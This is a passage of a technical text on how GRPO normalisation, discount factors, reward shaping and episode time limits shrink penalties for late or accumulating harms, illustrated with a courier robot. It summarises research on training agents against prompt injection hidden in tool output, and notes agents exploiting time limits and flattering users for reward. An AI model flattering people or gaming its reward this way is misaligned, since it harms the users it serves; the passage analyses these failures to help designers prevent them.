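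### Penalties that adjust during training

Separate normalisation has a clearer advantage when the training method adjusts the size of the penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with limits on how often a harm may occur. If violations exceed the limit, the penalty's multiplier rises, as with the courier robot's adjustable penalty.

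GRPO usually combines the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, so a higher multiplier on the safety cost also increases the divisor. Suppose the task reward and the safety cost vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a multiplier of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 1.41, and each part has an effective weight of 0.71. At a multiplier of 10, the safety cost has a weight of 0.995 and the task reward 0.0995. Raising the multiplier tenfold therefore increases the weight of the safety cost by only 41% and reduces that of the task reward by 86%. If there are several safety costs, raising the multiplier for one also reduces the weight of the others.

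Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each part before applying the multipliers. Their multipliers always add to 1, so raising one still lowers the rest, but the spread of the combined reward no longer affects the balance. They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent also had to keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Learning was more stable than with the usual order. They also report better adherence to the limits in simulated driving and a mathematics task. They acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

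Losing the penalty's size matters less here, because the designer expresses her judgement through the 1% limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same order of operations to train robots in a learned simulation of the world.

### Changing only the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean from the total reward, as GRPO does, but then divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards instead of by the standard deviation. The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which counts as 1. Correlations do not depend on scale, so a larger penalty no longer enlarges the denominator.

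The differences show up clearly in the group with one useful answer, two unhelpful ones and one harmful one. The task rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the moral rewards are 0 except for the penalty on the last answer. Each cell gives the advantages of a useful, an unhelpful and the harmful answer:

| Method | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41, 0, −1.41 | 0.59, 0.57, −1.73 |
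| Dr. GRPO | 1, 0, −1 | 25.75, 24.75, −75.25 |
| MO-GRPO, or GDPO with equal weights before the batch step | 2.31, 0, −2.31 | 2.31, 0, −2.31 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.61, 0, −0.61 | 15.8, 15.2, −46.1 |

With CorrGRPO, the useful answer's lead stays at 0.61 and the penalty still reflects how serious the harm is. But the harmful answer's advantage is −46, which creates the same risk as in Dr. GRPO that one prompt will dominate an update. The rewards in Hu and colleagues' experiments were mostly between −1.5 and 1.5, so the experiments do not show how an advantage of that size affects training.

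### Weights that shrink as a harm becomes rare

Two other methods change the weights during training to favour whatever the model has yet to learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from separate normalisation and multiply each reward's weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is how close the average reward is to its maximum, from 0 to 1. (This γ is an exponent and has nothing to do with the discount factor.) They used 0.75 in one of their main comparisons.

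This rule can be dangerous for a harm penalty. Suppose the model avoids injury in 99% of answers and succeeds at its task in 50%, and the designer weighted safety at 10 and the task at 1. The rule cuts the safety weight to 10 × 0.01^0.75 = 0.32 and the task weight to 0.59. Separate normalisation partly offsets this by widening the gap between harmful and harmless answers when harm is rare, but only by a factor of about two in a group of sixteen. The penalty still weakens as the model becomes safer, much as it did with PPO's running standard deviation and clipping.

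Wang and colleagues say their rule does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned. In 15 comparisons with GDPO on mathematics tests, models trained with their rule were more accurate in 12 and produced more overlong answers in 10, with one training run per setting. Accepting more overlong answers for better accuracy is sensible when the penalty enforces a length limit, but they did not test a safety reward.

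The stage-aware method of He and colleagues measures progress by the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, this ratio is 0.10 when 99% of answers are safe, compared with 1 for a task that succeeds half the time. The method then gives safety a tenth of the task's weight. The designer can also multiply the weights by fixed priorities. A priority of 10 for safety would make the weights equal in this example, but not if the rate of harm changed.

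The method also handles large negative rewards poorly, because it first shifts every reward to make it positive. If injuring someone scores −100 and trampling a flowerbed scores −1, the shift gives a harmless answer 100 and one that tramples a flowerbed 99. When half the answers trample a flowerbed and the other half are harmless, the ratio is 0.005, so the moral reward has almost no weight. He and colleagues note this compression as a limitation. They tested the method on tool calling and summaries, where it brought small gains, but not on safety.

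### Tests with safety rewards

Hu and colleagues trained agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns. One reward was 1 if the agent completed the user's task and the other was 1 if the attack failed. The agents trained in an environment called AgentDojo, and InjecAgent was new to them. The table gives the share of successful attacks:

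| Model | AgentDojo, GRPO | AgentDojo, CorrGRPO | InjecAgent, GRPO | InjecAgent, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 1.3% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.1% | 1.5% | 13.9% | 8.0% |

CorrGRPO did better on the unfamiliar test with all three models. On AgentDojo, it let slightly more attacks through with two of the models, but those two also completed more tasks under attack. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one group, CorrGRPO's reward gradient points in the same direction as GRPO's. The differences must come from the size of the updates and how much weight each prompt gets, so this result is the most direct evidence that reweighting prompts can affect safety. They did not run GDPO on this task.

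*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses GDPO in safety work, to train a model that judges the behaviour of other agents. Its three rewards, for correctly naming the type of failure, the real-world harm and the source of the risk, are normalised and then weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These reward accurate judgement and do not penalise the model for causing harm.

The group in which every answer is harmful turns out to be common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful requests with a reward that only distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. Half of their groups of eight contained no safe answer. If a fraction q of answers is safe, a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

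1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G.

If 5% of answers are safe and each group has eight answers, 34% of groups contain at least one safe answer. The model learns nothing about safety from the other two thirds or so, where every answer is unsafe. If only 1% of answers are safe, 8% of groups contain a safe one. A larger penalty cannot help, and neither can dropping the standard deviation or normalising the rewards separately, because all of these methods compare answers only within the group. An entropy bonus in the training objective can also spread probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. Chen and colleagues observed this on difficult prompts, where unsafe answers stayed frequent and became more varied.

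One remedy, Beacon, gives the model a safe answer to imitate, so it can still learn when all its own answers are unsafe. It also concentrates updates on the answers that differ most in advantage, uses different rewards for harmful and harmless requests, and applies the KL penalty only to harmless ones. The table shows the average of four error rates: harmful answers on three tests and needless refusals on a fourth.

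| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

Plain GRPO made three of the four models safer by this measure, so it can still work despite the missing signal. The last model's improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 0.4% to 26% on the fourth test but stayed at 0.4% with Beacon. Because Beacon changes several things at once, we can't tell from these totals how much of the gain came from the safe answers. The rewards in these experiments also treated every unsafe answer as equally bad, so a model could score well while still giving the worst ones.

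## How much does discounting shrink a late harm, and can that be defended?

Discounting shrinks a penalty for every step it takes to arrive, in addition to any change in size from clipping and normalisation. Suppose the courier robot can complete a delivery now by driving over an old drain cover. The cover cracks, and T steps later someone is certain to step on it and get hurt. The penalty for the injury in the designer's table is still −100, but only part of that enters the return.

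### The weight of a harm T steps away

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a penalty T steps away has a weight of γ^T, and the delivery is worth

10 − 100γ^T.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Weight after 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Weight after 1,000 steps | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| Delay that halves the weight | 6.6 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps |
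| Delay at which a delivery outweighs a certain injury | 22 steps | 230 steps | 2,302 steps |

At the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, a harm keeps a little over a third of its weight. At ten times that distance it has almost none. When γ is 0.99, an injury 229 steps away still costs slightly more than 10 and one 230 steps away slightly less, so from then on the robot should crack the cover. The last row of the table comes from

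T = log(trade-off ratio) / log(1/γ).

The limit grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 only moves the limit from 230 steps to 459.

The highest risk of injury the robot should accept rises with the delay, from 10% for an immediate injury to 20% for one 69 steps later and 27% for one 100 steps later.

Discounting also gives the robot a reason to delay harms. Putting off an imminent injury by two steps reduces the discounted penalty by about 2, so the robot gets a higher return by trampling a flowerbed to delay the injury, even though the person is hurt just as badly.

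### How long is a step?

The discount factor counts decisions, so its meaning in seconds or days depends on how often the robot decides. These are the figures for a γ of 0.99:

| Decisions | Weight halves after | A delivery outweighs a certain injury after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a second | 1.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 10 a second | 7 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 1 a minute | 69 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
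| 1 a day | 69 days | 230 days |

An engineer who installs a faster controller and leaves γ alone therefore makes the robot care less about what happens in a minute's time. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe such an agent as increasingly short-sighted. Their correction is to raise γ to the power of the new step length, measured in old steps. Going from ten decisions a second to fifty makes each step a fifth as long, so 0.99 becomes

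0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.998.

Rewards the agent collects at a steady rate also need rescaling. A penalty of 0.1 per step has to become 0.02, or the agent will be penalised five times as much per second of delay. One-off rewards, such as those for a delivery or an injury, can stay as they are.

The correction preserves the designer's trade-offs but doesn't make them easy to learn. With very short steps, a single action hardly affects the return, so all the actions in a state have almost equal values. Tallec and colleagues found that standard methods for estimating action values failed for this reason, even with a suitably adjusted γ.

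Small changes in γ can also have large effects. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. The same change nearly triples the weight of a harm 1,000 steps away.

### Can a larger penalty make up for the delay?

A designer who knows the delay can cancel the discount by dividing the penalty by γ^T. For an injury 230 steps away, she would set the penalty at −1,009 instead of −100, and after discounting it would count as −100.

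This fails if the delay varies. With a penalty of 1,009, an injury that comes after 10 steps counts as 912, so the robot would give up ninety-one deliveries to avoid it. An injury after 500 steps counts as 6.6, less than one delivery. She could choose a penalty that is right on average, but if the robot can tell slow harms from fast ones, we should still expect it to cause the slow ones.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, studied the general problem of how to train an agent with discounting so that it behaves as if it were maximising the undiscounted total. They proved that for a task of known length and any γ above 0, some substitute reward achieves this, but that in general it has to depend on the time as well as the state. The simplest way to build one is to divide every reward by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. The penalty for an injury then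 grows during the episode and, with γ at 0.99, reaches about 54 billion after 2,000 steps. This would bring back the problems of very large penalties, and any clipping in the code would undo the correction.

Their own method learns the substitute reward from experience. It compares pairs of runs and trains a network to give the higher discounted return to the run with the higher total. In one test, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step, or 0.5 per step in a puddle near the middle. The best route had a total of −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stayed in the puddle and ended with −11, because the smaller penalties came first and the penalty for never arriving came later. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned reward improved the results at every γ up to 0.99. It didn't help above 0.99, where training became unstable.

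### Why shaping gives the penalty back

A designer could also try to make the penalty arrive earlier with potential-based shaping. Suppose the designer gives every state with a cracked drain cover a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ at 0.99, cracking the cover then brings an immediate penalty of 99, which seems to solve the problem.

But each step on which the cover stays cracked brings

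0.99 × (−100) − (−100) = +1,

and the step on which the accident happens and the crack no longer matters brings +100. For any delay, these refunds have a discounted total of exactly 99. The robot is back where it started, with an injury worth 100γ^T. Shaping preserves the best policy, and here the best policy is the one the designer wanted to change.

The refund can be incomplete if an episode ends early. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that with a limit of H steps, the shaped return also includes the discounted potential of the last state, which depends on what the agent did. This might even discourage the robot from cracking covers, but only because the episode ended before the refund was complete.

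A charge without a refund does work. The designer can subtract 100 when the cover cracks and nothing when the person falls. Alternatively, she can leave the injury at −100 and charge 1 on every step from the crack until the accident. When γ is 0.99, the two parts add up to

(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + 100γ^T = 100(1 − γ^T) + 100γ^T = 100,

whatever the delay. The charge resembles interest on a debt, with the penalty as the debt and 1 − γ as the interest rate.

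This is an instance of a theorem by Pitis. Let U*(s, a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible, and U*(s′) the utility of the state that follows. For any γ below 1, the reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × expected U*(s′)

makes the truly best policy optimal. The catch is that a designer needs the best utilities to write this reward, and anyone who has them already knows what the robot should do. For a single well-understood danger, such as a cracked cover, she may be able to estimate them. The code must then recognise the danger before anyone gets hurt, but it need not predict when that will happen.

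### Keeping the sums finite

The most familiar defence of discounting is that it keeps the return finite when a task has no end. Without discounting, a robot that delivers a parcel every fifteen steps forever and one that takes twenty steps per parcel both earn an infinite total reward, so we can't rank them by their totals.

This defence doesn't apply to a trip that ends. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, compare reinforcement learning with older planning methods, which stop counting costs once a robot reaches its goal. If the goal is reachable, the total is finite without discounting. They write that an arbitrary discount factor "has little meaning in an engineering context", and prove that it can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. For example, suppose each step spent away from the depot costs 1 and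 the only way back costs 120 at once. Without discounting, staying away forever has an infinite total cost, but at a γ of 0.99 the total is only 100, so a robot that minimises the discounted total would never return.

For tasks without an end, the main alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues recommend this in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019). They argue that in such tasks discounting is fundamentally incompatible with function approximation, the use of a network that cannot represent every state separately. Such a network may have to accept worse behaviour in one state to get better behaviour in another. Discounted values score a policy separately for each state, so they don't rank two policies when each scores higher in some states.

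Average reward gives a recurring harm the same weight however late it starts, but it gives a single harm no weight, because a penalty of 100 averaged over an unlimited number of steps is zero. A robot that maximises average reward would injure someone once if doing so permanently raised its reward per step by any amount. A designer who worries about one serious injury would therefore do better with a high discount factor than with average reward.

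### Stable learning

The direct way to discount a late harm less is to raise γ. Tessler and Mannor cite David Blackwell's 1962 result that every task of known length has a critical discount factor, above which the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest total reward. For an injury that is sure to happen 1,000 steps after the cover cracks, the critical value is about 0.998. If the injury comes 100,000 steps after the crack, a little under three hours at ten decisions a second, the critical value is about 0.99998. No single γ below 1 is high enough for every task.

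Values that close to 1 are hard to train with. Tessler and Mannor found that the plain total on Hopper was highest at a γ of about 0.99. At lower values, the agent didn't plan far enough ahead, and at higher values, noise in the learning process made the results worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a similar conflict in agents that adjust another program's settings, where larger discount factors covered more of the task but made learning less stable.

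Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, examined the conflict most directly. They built three tasks for a simulated robot, each lasting up to 2,000 steps. In PointTSP, the robot had to visit fifteen zones as quickly as possible. TimedTSP gave each zone its own deadline, and missing any deadline ended the episode. In ColourMatch, the robot had to make six zones the same colour, and visiting a zone changed its colour.

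Researchers who wanted the highest undiscounted total reward trained standard PPO with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Setting γ to 1 matches that goal, but lower discount factors led to higher undiscounted totals on all three tasks.

The reason is that the value network can have trouble learning undiscounted returns. The undiscounted return from a state includes the effects of every random event until the end of the episode, so it varies enormously from run to run. A network that learns from a few runs can then fit the chance events in those runs instead of the true average. With a γ of 0.99, distant events contribute little to the return, so it varies much less.

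This is a strong practical defence of discounting, but the study also shows that the defence depends on the training method. Li and colleagues changed PPO so that its value network predicts how much the return varies as well as its average, and makes smaller updates where it predicts a lot of variation. With this change, undiscounted training matched or beat discounted training on all three tasks, although it usually needed more experience. They also built an agent in which they split the task by hand between one network that picks the next zone and another that steers towards it.

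On TimedTSP, the ranking of the agents depended on how the researchers scored them:

| Agent | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, trained at 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO, trained at 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Agent that picks zones, trained at 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

The discounted agent scored highest on the measure it was trained on but lowest on the one its designers cared about. In one layout, two zones were about to expire. The undiscounted agents went to them at once, while the discounted agents always visited the nearest zone first, and most soon lost the episode. In ColourMatch, the agent that picks zones beat standard PPO on both measures, so discounting can't explain every weakness.

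The ignored deadlines resemble the cracked drain cover in that a small gain now leads to a larger loss later, although none of these tasks involved injuring anyone.

### The chance that the process ends first

A further defence relies on reading 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. A reward T steps away then arrives with probability γ^T, so an agent that cares about expected reward should give it that weight. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, take this argument from the biologist Peter Sozou. They describe the danger by a hazard rate λ, the risk of ending per unit of time. If λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving until time t is

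e^(−λt) = γ^t, with γ = e^(−λ).

The argument is sound if the hazard is real. At ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 would mean that the courier robot lasts ten seconds on average and has about one chance in 400 of lasting a minute. A real robot might run for months without breaking down, and a hazard rate that matched this would give a γ extremely close to 1.

The chance that the robot will break down is a reason to discount its future deliveries, but not the pedestrian's injury. If the robot breaks down after cracking the cover, it will make no more deliveries, but the cover is still cracked and the pedestrian still falls. The chance that someone repairs the cover first would reduce the expected harm. The designer can include that chance in the model of the environment, where it lowers the weight of this harm without changing the weight of other harms.

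### What rationality requires

Pitis asked whether a rational agent has to discount at all. He started from seven axioms, four of them versions of the standard axioms of utility theory. One of the other three, dynamic consistency, requires that if the agent prefers one plan to another just before it takes an action, it still prefers that plan just after. Another, horizon continuity, requires that following a plan for the first n steps and then doing something else is as good as following it forever when n is large enough.

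From these he derived

utility = immediate reward + Γ(s, a) × expected utility of what follows,

where Γ can be different for every state and action. It can even be greater than 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Rational preferences therefore need not have a fixed γ. In one of his examples, an agent can walk along any of three paths on a cliff, and its preferences obey all the axioms. No fixed discount factor can reproduce them in a model with one state per path, and attempts to do so reverse the order of two of the paths.

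The requirement of long-run discounting comes from the horizon continuity axiom. Someone who thinks an injury matters equally however late it happens would reject that axiom for an endless task. In tasks that end, a γ of 1 satisfies all seven axioms, so they give no reason to discount the courier robot's injuries within a trip.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The hazard argument leads to a different curve when the hazard rate is uncertain. The longer a process has survived, the more likely it is that its hazard rate was low all along, so each further step should reduce the weight by less. Fedus and colleagues reproduce Sozou's result that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight becomes

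1/(1 + kt).

Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward or penalty t steps away by 1 + kt, and it fits the choices of people and animals in many experiments. With k at 0.01, the first step of delay reduces the weight by about 1%, as exponential discounting does with γ at 0.99. After 1,000 steps, however, the hyperbolic weight is 0.09, while the exponential weight is 0.00004. If the penalty for an injury is ten times the reward for a delivery, a certain injury outweighs an immediate delivery until the injury is 900 steps away, compared with about 230 steps under exponential discounting.

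Hyperbolic discounting makes the robot's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the injury comes 1,000 steps after the delivery. When the robot is 100 steps from the cover, the discounted value of the delivery is 10/2 = 5 and the discounted harm of the injury is 100/12 = 8.3, so it plans to go round. When it arrives, the delivery is worth 10 and the harm is 100/11 = 9.1, so it drives over the cover. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a more familiar example, in which someone buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then prefers to go home.

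They cite a proof that only exponential discounting, with a weight of γ^t, avoids such reversals. That is a reason to keep the usual shape of the curve, but not to prefer any particular steepness. Even a γ of 1, which gives every time the same weight, avoids reversals.

Skalse and Abate also describe bounded planning, which counts rewards in full for n steps and ignores everything later. A robot would incur the full penalty for an injury within n steps, but it could avoid the penalty entirely by delaying the injury past step n.

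### Discount factors that depend on the state

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, trained a network to choose a discount factor, γ, between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. If the network is trained to reduce the errors in the agent's value estimates, it can lower γ so that the estimates depend less on the future. They therefore compared each one-step estimate with a return over several steps, which used a separate discount factor.

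On a navigation task that also records a safety cost, an agent with a fixed γ had an average cost of 52.5, while one with learned discount factors had an average cost of 29.4 and slightly higher rewards. Results varied widely, with a spread of 41 for the first agent and 19 for the second, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that a single γ can be a poor compromise.

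A network of this kind learns discount factors that make values easier to estimate, and these tend to be lower where the next step poorly predicts what happens later. An unusual harm with a long and unpredictable delay may therefore get less weight than under a fixed γ. A designer with a moral reason to vary γ would have to set it by hand, for instance to 1 on every step between the crack and the accident. The injury would then keep its full weight, but so would everything else that happens after those steps.

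### Giving later rewards more weight

Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, went further and moved the peak of the curve into the future. Their weights combine several discount factors. In the simplest case, with two equal factors, a reward t steps away has a weight of

(t + 1)γ^t.

With this method and a γ of 0.99, the weight on a reward rises from 1 at the present step to about 37 after 99 steps, then falls. The method is meant for tasks in which an agent must give up something now for a better result later. In one of the test mazes, one arm holds a small reward and the other a larger one, and crossing a corridor brings a penalty.

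This trade is dangerous for moral penalties. The robot would give far more weight to the cracked cover, since an injury 99 steps away would count as 3,700. But a delivery 99 steps away would count as 370, so the best policy would have the robot injure someone immediately, for a penalty of 100, if that were the only way to make the later delivery. The best policy also depends on both the state and how much time has passed, which makes it harder to learn and check.

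### The ethical dispute

Philosophers and economists have argued for about a century over whether a benefit or harm should count for less merely because it comes later. They call this kind of discounting pure time preference. It is different from discounting money on the grounds that future people may be richer, or discounting an event on the grounds that it may never happen.

The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger can't excuse himself by pointing out how far away the stranger was, and Parfit thought a delay was no better an excuse. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), he and the economist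 Tyler Cowen went through the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the greater wealth of later generations. They argued that we should count each reason separately, because none grows at a fixed rate with time.

Other economists defend a positive rate. William Nordhaus argues that a model of climate policy should fit observed interest rates and savings, which reflect how people actually weigh the future. Kenneth Arrow argued that without time preference, the present generation might have to save an unreasonable share of its income for the very large number of people who will live later. He thought morality allows people to favour themselves to some extent.

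In climate economics the choice of rate makes a large difference. The Stern Review, a report for the British government in 2006, used a rate of pure time preference of 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus has used 1.5%. For a harm in 100 years, the weights are

1/1.001¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 1/1.015¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23.

Both rates are tiny compared with the ones in reinforcement learning. At Nordhaus's rate, an injury ten times as bad as a delivery is good would still outweigh the delivery if it happened up to about 155 years later, and at Stern's rate, up to about 2,300 years later. For a courier robot with a γ of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the delivery outweighs the injury if the injury happens more than 23 seconds later. Even at one decision a day, a γ of 0.99 amounts to an interest rate of about 3,800% a year.

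The defences of a positive rate give little support to an ordinary discount factor. Arrow worried about how much one generation must sacrifice for all later ones, but avoiding an injury to a pedestrian half a minute from now requires no such sacrifice. Nordhaus's appeal to observed behaviour doesn't help either, since few people would accept that an injury matters half as much if it happens seven seconds later.

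### Two reasons for choosing a rate

Engineers rarely choose γ to express a view about how much the future matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish two roles for it. γ is part of the problem definition if the designer wants a discounted total. If she wants the undiscounted total, setting γ below 1 is a way to reduce noise in the estimates by accepting some error in the objective. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that researchers often lower it to make training more stable.

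The discount factor γ affects training in the same way whatever the reason for choosing it. If an engineer lowers γ from 0.999 to 0.99 to steady the learning curves, a delivery will outweigh an injury that is certain to happen once the injury is 230 steps away, rather than 2,302, even if nobody on the team has thought about late injuries.

A designer can keep the two choices apart by deciding before training how much a late harm should count, then scoring the trained robot by that standard whatever γ the training used. Li and colleagues did this when they scored discounted agents by their undiscounted totals. For the courier robot, the test would subtract the full 100 for the cracked cover whether someone fell after 10 steps or after 1,000. If the robot failed, the designer could penalise it for cracking the cover or raise γ. The penalty affects only this danger, while a higher γ also makes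 lasting gains worth more, which at the snack stall was enough to make an immediate injury worthwhile.

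## Why do slowly accumulating harms escape the agent's objective?

Some harms build up in small amounts over a long time, unlike the single injury to the person who steps on the cracked drain cover. Suppose the courier robot saves time worth a reward of 1 by leaving a worn-out battery beside the pond instead of taking it to the recycling point. The battery then leaks, and the designer's reward function subtracts 0.02 on every later step. Over 1,000 steps, these penalties total 20, twenty times the gain.

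With γ below 1, the robot counts less than that, because each step of leaking is discounted for its own delay:

0.02 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + … + γ¹⁰⁰⁰).

| γ | Harm the robot counts | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | Leave the battery |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | Leave the battery |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Leave the battery |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | Recycle it |
| 0.999 | 12.6 | Recycle it |
| 1 | 20 | Recycle it |

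The robot switches from leaving the battery by the pond to recycling it when γ rises above about 0.98. At 0.99 it recycles the battery, but it counts only a tenth of the harm. If the penalty for the trip to the recycling point were 2 instead of 1, it would leave the battery by the pond.

A lower γ is more dangerous here, whereas a higher one was at the snack stall, because the harm is now spread over time instead of the benefit. A designer can't choose a cautious value of γ without knowing which of the two cases the robot will meet.

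Raising the penalty makes quick harms count far too much, as it did with the drain cover. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of about 1.05 per step makes a permanent leak count as 20, but a leak that someone stops after ten steps counts as 8 instead of 0.2.

### When the episode stops first

Training usually runs in episodes with a time limit, which can leave part of a slow harm out of the objective even without discounting. Suppose γ is 1, episodes last 1,000 steps and the robot can see how much time is left. Leaving a battery with n steps to go costs 0.02n, which is less than 1 when n is below 50. The best policy is to recycle batteries for most of the episode and leave them by the pond once fewer than 50 steps remain. With γ at 0.99, the robot should start leaving them with 69 steps to go.

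Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tiny task with the same structure. The agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step and can't go back. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Similarly, when they limited episodes to 300 steps and showed the agent the time remaining, the one-legged Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

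A deadline can also make a dangerous action worthwhile. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue and earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Waiting moves it forward one slot half the time. Overtaking does so 80% of the time but has a 10% risk of a collision, which ends the episode. With one slot and one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With unlimited time, waiting always succeeds eventually, while a car that keeps trying to overtake has a one in nine chance of colliding before it advances a slot. The collision carries no penalty of its own, so the time left largely determines how much danger the agent should accept.

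A robot that can't see the clock can't time its actions this way, but the limit on episode length may still lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose a battery wears out once per episode, at a random step, and the robot judges each option by its average undiscounted return. In episodes of 100 steps, 49.5 steps remain on average, so leaving the battery reduces the return by an average of 0.99, and the robot should always leave it. In episodes of 200 steps the average reduction is 1.99, so the robot should never leave it.

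### Estimating what comes after the cut

In these examples, the training code treats the time limit as a real end, after which there is nothing to gain or lose. That is correct for a match with a final whistle. The pond, however, is still there after step 1,000, and the limit exists only because engineers want to restart the simulation. For such truncations, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of what would have followed. The two training targets for the last step are

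real end: reward
truncation: reward + γ × estimated value of the next state.

With γ at 0.99, a permanent leak with a penalty of 0.02 per step lowers the value of a state by 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If the code treats the time limit as a real end, leaving a battery on the last step is worth 1. If the code includes an accurate estimate of the value after the limit, leaving the battery is worth 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98, so the robot should recycle it however late it is.

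With this correction, the Hopper agent of Pardo and colleagues could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training on episodes of a few hundred steps. Reda and colleagues also report clear improvements on the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, but add that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience, which use an estimate after a time limit but not after a true ending.

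The estimate can only reflect what the robot has learned from other steps. If the robot has often seen leaking batteries, the value network can learn that they bring a penalty of 0.02 per step and count that penalty past the time limit. But suppose a battery's casing takes 1,500 steps to leak, and every episode starts with a clean park and stops after 1,000. The robot never receives a penalty for the leak, so it learns that a battery beside the pond brings no penalty, and the estimate at the cutoff includes none either. A million more episodes of the same kind would only reinforce this estimate.

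Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable predictions, and that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach some states. They suggest varying the starting states. The designer could begin some episodes with batteries that have already been by the pond for 1,400 steps, as long as the robot can observe their age. But she would only think to do this if she already suspected the leak.

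The correction also tends to bring discounting back, because the estimate must stay finite in a task that never ends. The robot then accounts for the time after the cut, but still counts only a small part of the harm from a permanent leak.

### One answer at a time

Developers often train language models on one answer or task at a time and give a reward at the end. In its basic form, GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, so there is no discounting within the answer. A dangerous first sentence affects the reward as much as a dangerous last one. But the episode ends with the answer's last token, so anything the answer causes afterwards has no effect on training unless the reward already reflects it.

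Suppose flattering a user raises the score for an answer by 1 and makes each of the user's next 1,000 decisions worse by 0.02. If the score reflects only how pleasant the answer is, the agent gains by flattering. Treating sixty conversations as one episode, with one decision between each conversation and the next, would help only partly. Flattery in the first conversation would then count as 1.18 of later harm, enough to deter it, but from the eleventh conversation onwards the counted harm would be less than 1, so the agent would gain by flattering again.

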